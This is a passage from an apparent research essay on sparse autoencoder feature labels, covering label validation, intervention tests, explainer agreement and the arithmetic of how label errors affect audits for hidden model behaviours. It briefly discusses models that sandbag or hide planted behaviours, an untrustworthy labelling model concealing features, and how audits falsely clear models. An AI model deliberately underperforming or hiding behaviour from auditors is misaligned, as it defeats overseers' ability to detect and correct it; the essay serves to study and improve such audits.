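Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features selected as reasoning features respond to more than such phrases. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose peak activations differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. This is the difference ranking described in the earlier section on searching for suspicious features, but with each difference divided by the spread of the activations to give an effect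 size called Cohen's d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The researchers then took ordinary web text and inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most activated each feature. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting effects as small as 0.2. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

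Features that passed this test went on to a harder one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detected and tried to construct two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature above half its peak activation. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning in a strongly activating passage but reduced activation below a twentieth of that peak. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

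The result is strong evidence that ranking high in a comparison doesn't justify labeling one of these features "reasoning". It is weaker evidence that the features have nothing to do with reasoning. Ma and colleagues require a feature to ignore stock phrases and keep firing through every paraphrase that preserves the logic. Many features with good labels would probably fail this strict standard if someone searched this hard for exceptions. It would help to run the same procedure on some uncontroversial features, such as one for Hebrew text, and see how many pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both the phrases and the reasoning, or that the model might spread reasoning across many features.

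They offer a mathematical reason to expect features for stock phrases. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning passage is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where v₁ is a fixed direction for the phrase, and g varies from passage to passage over k − 1 other directions. In this simplified model, the SAE's penalty on activity shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The phrase, with its whole strength a in one direction, easily survives. The varied part is spread thinly, with only about b/√(k − 1) in each direction.

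Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and λ is 0.6. The phrase keeps 0.7 of its strength. A typical component of the varied part is about 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.3, and by Ma and colleagues' formula less than 0.3% of that part's squared size remains. They don't claim that real SAEs train this way, but the example shows how an SAE could keep the phrase and lose most of the reasoning.

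*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) suggests that Ma and colleagues' finding may not extend to every kind of SAE. It tests SAEs whose features describe whole chunks of text, using relations such as planning, backtracking and induction. One set of rewritten passages keeps the relation but removes the words that signal it, and another keeps the words but removes the relation. Some chunk-level features passed these controls, including one that still fired on a change of plan after words such as "wait" had been removed. The combined score averages the two success rates, so a feature that never fired would get 50%, and readers need to see both rates.

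### What a successful intervention proves

Ma and colleagues use the example of a feature for the word "wait" to explain why steering doesn't establish what a feature represents. Raising the feature's activation would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then go back and correct a mistake. This would appear to confirm the label "self-correction", but the model already tends to reconsider after "wait", so the feature only has to produce the word.

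As with the Dallas swap, the outcome of an intervention doesn't depend on what the features are called. If removing the "video" feature changes how the model continues "The video shows the suspect leaving the", the feature matters on that prompt. But we would expect some change whether the right label is "video" or "recorded evidence", so we can't use the result to choose between them.

An intervention can test a label if the label predicts a particular effect and competing labels don't. The label "say Austin" predicts that removing the feature will lower the score for "Austin" specifically. Liu and Deng tested features with coherent promoted tokens in this way. They removed 100 of these features per layer, paired each with a comparable feature that had no coherent list, and measured the change in the score of the token most associated with the feature. The change was larger for the coherent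 feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This is good evidence about what the features promote. Liu and Deng note that removing a feature is not the right test of which tokens activate it, so a label about the activating text has to be tested with text.

Ma and colleagues' own steering results are also hard to interpret. When they amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They summarise the effects of steering as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two falls are large. Strong steering in almost any direction can damage a model's answers, so these falls don't show that the features represent reasoning.

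Controls help rule out such general damage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines were competitive with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures. A feature that passes a test therefore needs to be compared with a random feature given the same number of attempts.

Repeated testing can also produce false positives, because an investigator who keeps removing a feature on new prompts until the effect looks significant will sometimes get that result by chance. Khera's 2026 workshop paper, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a test that the investigator can stop at any point without raising the false positive rate. This test checks whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, so it too leaves the label untested.

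### Predicting an intervention from a discovery score

Interventions take time, so investigators often choose which features to alter by how closely each one's activity is related to the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this can be a poor guide to which features are worth altering.

Suppose that two features always fire together with equal strength, but only the second affects the answer. The first feature will then have a perfect statistical relationship with the answer, but changing it alone will not change the answer. No amount of ordinary text would reveal that the first feature has no effect, because the two always fire together there.

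Gradients provide the missing information. Guo and colleagues use them to estimate the effect of an intervention as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where H is the model's activations, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them, F is the score of the answer, and the average is over prompts. The calculation takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, which is much cheaper than removing every candidate in turn.

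In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. A statistical method selected 39 features as important for this type of question. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer, although it was active on a prompt about the right country. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

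The broader results were similar. Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect. Linear probes were right in only 17% to 35%. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they often predicted no change for features that fire earlier. Each of those predictions counted as wrong, so the low scores don't mean that the probes reliably predicted the opposite direction. The gradient also picked the candidate with the strongest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the original ranking picked it in 3.

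The gradient is accurate only for changes that aren't too large. When Guo and colleagues steered features to five times their maximum observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half. Their experiments also cover only one layer per model and short tasks with known answers. An auditor should rank features by activity to find candidates, then use gradients to decide which ones to steer. Neither measure shows whether the candidates' labels are right.

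### Agreement between explainers

All these tests take work on each feature. An easier approach is to have several language models label the same feature and trust the labels they agree on. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool around this idea and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity to the passages.

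The tool splits the labels into phrases, groups those with similar meanings, and calculates agreement as

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\,w_k$$

N is the number of explainers, n_k is the number that contributed to group k, and w_k is the weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer's phrases have a total weight of 1, so a long label doesn't count for more than a short one. If three explainers each give a one-phrase label, S is 1 when all three labels match and 1/3 when only two do.

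Users then sort the features into five categories:

- In incoherent splitting, two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.
- A well-explained feature has labels that match its activating passages.
- Missed syntax means that the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- Missed context means that they omit a shared topic or tone.
- Noisy activation means that the passages have no coherent pattern to describe.

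The categories need different remedies. A better prompt for the explainer might recover a missed prefix, but it can't help with a noisy feature. Incoherent splitting is easy to miss when reading one feature at a time. For instance, one feature fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state". The second feature's label was accurate, but the first feature apparently covered every word beginning with "sta" except "state".

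Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours. Each assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. One of the tool's designers then consulted judgements from Claude Opus 4.8 and made a reference set by categorising the 233 features that at least one researcher had categorised by hand. The table compares the results with this reference set using macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

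| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic rules based on the scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts, with the classifiers | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand-sorted features only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Classifier's extensions of one expert's judgements | 0.23–0.29 |

Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgements, but three experts together did about as well as each did alone on the features they had read. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human judgements, and majority voting added little. An auditor should therefore have the features that matter read, by one careful reader if necessary, and not rely on a classifier to extend those readings.

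The automatic rules classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and recognised only 10% as noisy, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. This comparison may make the scores look worse than they are, because the default rule accepted an average above 0.35, although guessing should give about 0.5. The experts still found the scores of little use. Only one consulted them to confirm judgements, and that expert never changed a judgement because of them.

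According to the experts' results, 43% to 46% of all features are noisy and 45% to 51% are well explained. The classifier made most of those assignments, so the percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues also say that output features may need their own category. A feature that promotes one word after many unrelated phrases would look noisy to someone reading only the phrases.

Agreement between explainers can also mislead people. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before reading the passages. For a feature with the phrase "missing", the expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed that "citation omitted" expressed the idea, and reversed three judgements in this way. The two experts who read the passages first didn't have this problem, so it seems best to form a view of the evidence before looking at any label.

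The larger weakness is that explainers can make the same mistakes. If three explainers each gave misleading labels for one feature in three, and their errors were independent, all three would mislead on only one feature in 27. But if they always made the same errors, all three would mislead on one feature in three, and we would learn nothing new from their agreement. Explainers are likely to share errors when they were trained on similar text and see similar passages. For example, if all three saw only passages about courtroom videos, they might all wrongly label the feature "video". The label would still score well, because the random non-activating passages used in scoring seldom mention video. An untrustworthy labelling model could also write labels that conceal what a feature does.

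Adding another kind of evidence therefore helps more than adding another explainer. One of the experts wanted to type new text into the tool and see whether the feature fired, which would have exposed the "video" mistake at once. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without any activating passages. If that model and an ordinary explainer both produced the label "recorded evidence", their agreement would be stronger evidence for the label than agreement between two explainers that had read the same passages. This would not hold if the model had learned to write descriptions from labels with the same faults.

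## How much label error an investigation can tolerate

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would corrupt a known share of the feature labels, repeat an investigation, and measure how much worse it goes. The closest is Birardi and Paulo's swap test, where shuffling the names of the human-made groups cut the number of successful swaps from 38 out of 49 to none. That test compares only intact and shuffled names, so it doesn't show what happens when 10% or 30% of labels are wrong. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) also uses shuffling, but it randomly reassigns activations among features and doesn't involve labels. It finds that the SAE then reconstructs the model's activations much less well.

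### Measurements that come close

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a feature detects the concept named in its label. For each layer studied, the researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 features. GPT-4o mini wrote passages containing each concept, and the researchers mixed these with passages that didn't contain it, including some that used a related word in another sense. Features chosen by their labels separated the two kinds of passage with an average AUROC of 0.695, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers used a small set of training passages instead of the labels to pick the best feature in the whole SAE, the average rose to 0.917.

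The gap of 0.22 is a rough estimate of how much detection suffers when an investigator trusts the label, and it is probably too high. A feature with a good label may still fail to fire on new text, and a search through thousands of features will often find a better detector even when the label is right. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. For steering, choosing features with training passages instead of labels didn't help (0.157 against 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2), so the loss from trusting a label also depends on what the investigator wants to do with the feature.

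Researchers in a neighbouring field corrupt labels on purpose. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then uses them to choose its answer. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped each concept label in the training data with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and found that some designs and training methods withstood this much better than others. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting a model's predicted concepts improved its accuracy less as label noise increased, whichever concepts people corrected first.

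I wouldn't apply those results to audits, because a network trained on thousands of noisy labels can average out random mistakes, while an auditor usually reads one label per feature. Instead, I use the calculations below to find out which errors matter most. The inputs are illustrative except where a study supplies them.

### Searching for leads

Suppose that an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 20 are relevant to a hidden behaviour. A label search finds 70% of the relevant ones, close to the share of labels in the 50-feature check that didn't mislead. It also returns 0.5% of the irrelevant ones. The auditor gets 14 true leads and about 82 false ones. In general,

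$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rh}{Rh + (N-R)f}$$

where N is the number of features, R the number of relevant ones, h the share of those that the search finds, and f the share of irrelevant features that it returns. Here the precision is 15%.

An auditor can tolerate this much label error because testing all 96 features, at $0.39 to $1.70 each, costs about $37 to $163. Even someone who opens only ten of the 96 feature pages at random has an 81% chance of seeing at least one relevant feature, although they still have to recognise it.

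*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a cheaper agent that revises a label over four rounds of testing. It costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini and an estimated $0.13 or less with frontier models. At the GPT-4o mini price, testing the 96 leads would cost 58 cents and testing the whole SAE about $98. These tests are presumably less thorough than the ones Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent ran, but at that price an auditor has little reason to leave the other 16,288 features untested.

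Tests can also give wrong results. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to explain predictions about clinical trials, applied two interpretability tests to SAE features and random directions. On one task, 46% of SAE features and 20% of random directions passed the standard test. On a harder test, 25% of SAE features and 4% of random directions passed. If false leads passed at the same rates as random directions, about 16 of the 82 would survive the standard test and about three would survive the harder one. The harder test would presumably also reject more of the true leads.

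False matches and misses have very different consequences. If f doubles to 1%, the auditor has to test another 82 features, which costs at most $139. If h halves to 35%, seven more relevant features drop out of the results, and testing the results can't recover them. Precision falls to 8% in both cases, so it's a poor guide to how well a search is going.

A search can tolerate more misses when there are more relevant features. If there are 20 and misses are independent, a search that finds each one only 10% of the time still finds at least one in 88% of audits. If there is only one, the search finds it in 10% of audits. Wide SAEs may tolerate less label error. Puri and colleagues point out that a slightly inaccurate description may be close enough to activate a feature in a small SAE but fail in a larger one, where features are more specific.

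Searching again from a different starting point can find some features that the first search missed. When GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a Portuguese feature in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, it first listed the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages. The feature it chose was in none of those lists and turned up only in later tests. Sol had no labels, so better labels wouldn't have prevented the initial miss.

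A lead only has to justify a closer look. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies whether auditors can detect models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In one such model, a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was significantly more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat. The researchers say that auditors might have taken this as evidence of sandbagging. That conclusion would have been correct, but an honest model might also become less sure of itself on hard questions. The difference was clearest in comparison with the original Llama and a password-unlocked version of the same model, which makes the lead more convincing. The researchers call such features weak evidence, and they disagree among themselves about how much SAEs would have helped the auditors.

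Tatsat and Shater set a similar standard for their own labels, which they call "brief interpretability anchors". They use Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check rather than as the truth, which is enough when a label serves as a lead.

### Explaining an answer in three steps

An explanation tolerates less label error because every step has to be right. Suppose an explanation has three steps, such as recognising Dallas, recalling Texas and preparing the name of a capital. The investigator reads each step from one label and has a 0.62 probability of getting it right, which is the share of labels that met all five criteria in the 50-feature check. If errors are independent, the whole explanation is right 24% of the time (0.62³).

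That figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Leaving out the three labels that were correct but unreadable raises the probability for each step to 0.68 and for the whole account to 31%. If only the plainly false labels count as errors, the figures are 0.96 and 88%. These higher figures may be fair for a loose question, such as whether place names affected the answer at all, but the lower ones seem closer for a claim about what each feature contributed. For a three-step account to be right 90% of the time, each step must be right about 97% of the time.

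One wrong label can also reverse the conclusion. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a decision attributed to a neuron labeled "lung opacity" when the neuron responds to hospital-specific markings. A doctor would read the explanation as sound medical reasoning, although the system was relying on where the scan came from.

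Grouping offers some protection. Suppose that each step rests on five features with independently written labels, and the investigator accepts whatever reading at least three of them support. The probability that a step is right becomes

$$P_5 = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

where p is the probability that one label is right. For p = 0.62, each step rises to 0.72 and the account to 37%. For p = 0.8, a single label per step gives an account that is right 51% of the time. With groups of five, each step rises to 0.94 and the account to 84%.

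Taking the majority improves accuracy much more when labels are good than when they are mediocre, and it reduces accuracy when labels are wrong more often than right. If each label has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Some published labels are close to the point where taking the majority stops helping. Meng and colleagues read the evidence for 200 random features from a large SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top-activating texts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. Even if an investigator discarded every incoherent feature first, a majority reading would be right only about 52% of the time.

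The formula slightly overstates the risk of misreading a group, because it assumes that all wrong labels suggest the same wrong reading. If three features in a Texas group are wrongly labeled "prairie wildlife", "court rulings" and "short substrings", two labels that mention Texas are enough to stand out. But wrong labels differ like this only when the errors have different causes.

### When five labels share one mistake

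Errors in feature labels often aren't independent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their explainer for consistency with the descriptions in two public collections, one from Neuronpedia and one from the research lab Transluce. An investigator who compares labels from those sites may therefore be comparing two descriptions from the same explainer. If that explainer tends to describe the activating text and leave out what a feature promotes, it will probably do so for all five features in a group.

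A simple way to include this is to suppose that in a fraction c of cases the five labels are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they are independent. A step is then right with probability

$$cp + (1-c)P_5$$

| How often the five labels succeed or fail together | Step, p = 0.62 | Account, p = 0.62 | Step, p = 0.8 | Account, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.72 | 37% | 0.94 | 84% |
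| Half the time | 0.67 | 30% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Always | 0.62 | 24% | 0.80 | 51% |

In the bottom row, the other four labels add nothing.

The table assumes that the three steps still fail independently. If one cause made all the labels in the graph right or wrong together, the account would be right as often as a single label, 62% or 80% of the time. That is better than the bottom row, but the failures would be harder to notice because the wrong labels would fit together, and an investigator would see no odd one to recheck.

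Collecting more labels of the same kind won't expose a systematic error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 labelled documents whose labels were often wrong in the same direction because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on those labels learned to reproduce the errors with high confidence. This makes software that looks for disagreement between labels and a model's predictions unreliable, so finding the error rate took human review.

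The scores that Kim and colleagues use as a second check may share the explainers' biases, because language models produce them too. Human review could be more affordable than it looks in some settings. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of a crowdsourced study of neuron explanations from $108,000 to $720, but that study covered vision models, where a person can judge an image at a glance.

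Testing the labels seems to me a better use of money than voting. If tests raised the reliability of each step to 0.95, the account would be right 86% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote of ordinary labels. For three groups of five features, the tests would cost about $6 to $26 at the prices above.

Anyone basing a safety claim on an explanation should also check the computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that safety guarantees from interpretability require a way to confirm that the explanation is faithful to the model. The researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, to confirm that removing the parts they consider relevant destroys performance. I would want both this check and tests of the labels for each step the conclusion depends on.

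### Clearing a model

Clearance is the conclusion that a model doesn't have a behaviour because the audit found no sign of it. If the audit works by finding relevant features, a clearance is false when the model has the behaviour and the auditor misses all r of those features. If the auditor misses each one with probability m, independently, the probability of missing them all is

$$m^r$$

If an audit misses each relevant feature independently with probability m = 0.3, the probability of missing all of them is 2.7% for three features and about one in 29 billion for 20. The second figure is not credible for a real audit. When misses share a cause, the probability of missing every feature can be as high as m.

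| Relevant features | Independent misses | One third of each feature's miss risk is shared | Fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% | 30% |
| 20 | Less than one in a billion | 10% | 30% |

In the third column, a single problem hides every relevant feature in one audit out of ten, and the remaining misses are independent. Extra features then help very little, because the risk of missing all of them can't fall below 10%.

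The audits described earlier had several possible causes of this kind, such as deception labels that describe the topic of deception rather than deceptive behavior, or a filter that rejects every relevant label. Searching the same labels twice doesn't reduce any of these risks. Difference ranking or direct questioning might, because they miss different things than a label search does.

Even a weak audit can produce leads worth following, but its silence is worth very little. Suppose that one model in ten hides something and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Suppose also that it misses 64.5% of hidden behaviours, which is how often the agent in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues failed with chat alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model hides something after the audit finds nothing is

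$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.645}{0.1 \times 0.645 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.074$$

A clean audit result lowers the risk that the model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to 7.4%. If the audit instead flags the model, the risk rises to 28%, which easily justifies more work. For a clean result to lower the risk to 0.4%, the audit could miss only 3% of hidden behaviours.

A false clearance is also harder to catch than a false lead, because people usually stop investigating once they have cleared a model.

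An auditor can estimate the miss rate by planting behaviours and counting how many the audit finds. This takes more successes than one might expect. Even if the audit finds all n planted behaviours, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 26% for ten behaviours, 9.5% for 30, and just under 5% for 59. The planted behaviours also have to resemble the one that the auditor is worried about. Several models with the same behaviour don't count as separate tests, because whatever hides the behaviour in one may hide it in the others.

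### Why the "Texas" result looks so much better

The pipeline of Patel and colleagues found the right state or country in 97 of 100 graphs, which seems hard to square with an account that is right 24% of the time. But finding the place required only one group with the expected name. If each of k relevant features has a 0.62 chance of a label that suggests the place, at least one label will do so with probability

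$$1 - 0.38^k$$

This is 62% for one feature, 95% for three and 98% for four. Three or four relevant features per graph would therefore be enough to explain the result, even if the labels were no more accurate than those in the 50-feature check.

The explainer's instructions probably help as well. They tell it to include a specific name that recurs in the activating passages, "even in a minority of them". This makes it more likely that some label will mention Texas, but also that "Texas" will appear in the label of a feature that mostly responds to something else.

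Redundancy works so well here because the researchers knew which name to look for. An investigator who doesn't know the answer has a "Texas" group alongside several others and must decide which are steps in the computation. A wrong group can then make the account wrong, so the arithmetic for explanations applies again.

### An experiment that would measure tolerance

The AuditBench comparison suggested earlier, with existing, expert and shuffled labels, would show whether labels help an agent at all. Measuring how much label error the agent can tolerate requires plotting its performance at several known error rates between those of the expert and shuffled labels.

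The researchers would first test and correct the label of every feature the tool can show the agent, so the error rate starts close to zero. They would then replace 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of those labels with wrong ones. Every run at a given level should use the same replacements, and the label filters should run again each time.

They would need to do this in two ways. The first is to shuffle the labels at random so that no feature keeps its own. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) did this with the parts of an SAE to check a matching method, and allowed at most one pair in twenty to pass if the method was working. A label experiment could likewise set a maximum success rate for fully shuffled labels in advance. If agents exceeded it, they would be getting the answer from something other than the labels.

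The second way is to introduce the same number of errors with a shared cause. For example, the researchers could give every feature that tracks deceptive conduct a label about courtroom scenes, or remove the output role from every "say X" label. Testing only random errors would probably make the labels look safer than they are. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, makes a similar point about a difference between paired cases. Randomly swapping the labels in a fraction ε of the pairs multiplies that difference by 1 − 2ε on average, so random swaps can only shrink it, while errors that depend on the score could enlarge it.

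Some agents should get no labels, because an agent may guess a hidden behaviour from conversation alone, and that success shouldn't count as evidence that the labels helped. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar problem with some existing tests, where descriptions of a model's activations added nothing to what the describing model could work out from the input text.

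AuditBench's 56 models are a good starting point, but all of them hide something, so they can't show how often an agent accuses a clean model or how far to trust it when it clears one. Researchers would have to add models with similar training and no planted behaviour, and let the agent answer "nothing found". *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) is a useful precedent. In that study, GPT-6 Astra audited models with and without planted flaws through a tool that returned answers in the same form for both. The study's researchers kept a record of every call and checked for attempts to look inside the tool.

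Researchers should test whether a label misled an agent by running the same cases with correct and corrupted labels and comparing the results, rather than by asking the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) used this kind of paired design to study misleading tool output, with 960 graded answers on 32 cases. An agent's own account may not reveal the label's influence. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents that followed a false finding didn't record that it conflicted with their own earlier reading. Depending on the condition, they cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer in 67% to 100% of cases.

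Explanations are harder to score. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which predicts how well chemicals dissolve, compared explanations written from a trained predictor with ones written from a randomised predictor. The two sets agreed little, which showed that the evidence affected the text, but an explanation can follow its evidence closely and still be wrong. Published accounts aren't fully reliable for checking explanations either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) re-examined a component that earlier work had described as attending to the previous token, and found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Researchers could check explanations more reliably on tasks such as small sums, where they can plot a feature's activity on every input.

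The experiment would need about 390 independent runs for each set of labels to detect a fall in success from 50% to 40% with 80% power. AuditBench used 896 runs per tool, but they covered only 14 behaviours, so adding behaviours would help more than adding runs.

The tolerance for each use would be the highest error rate that keeps success within an agreed margin δ of the result with correct labels:

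$$\varepsilon^* = \max\{\varepsilon : S(0) - S(\varepsilon') \le \delta \text{ for all } \varepsilon' \le \varepsilon\}$$

S(ε) is the success rate when a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. The researchers would estimate it separately for search, explanation and clearance, and for random errors and shared errors (those with a common cause). If the arithmetic above is roughly right, search should still work when well over 30% of labels are randomly wrong, as long as there are many relevant features, and clearance should fail at a much lower error rate when the errors are shared.
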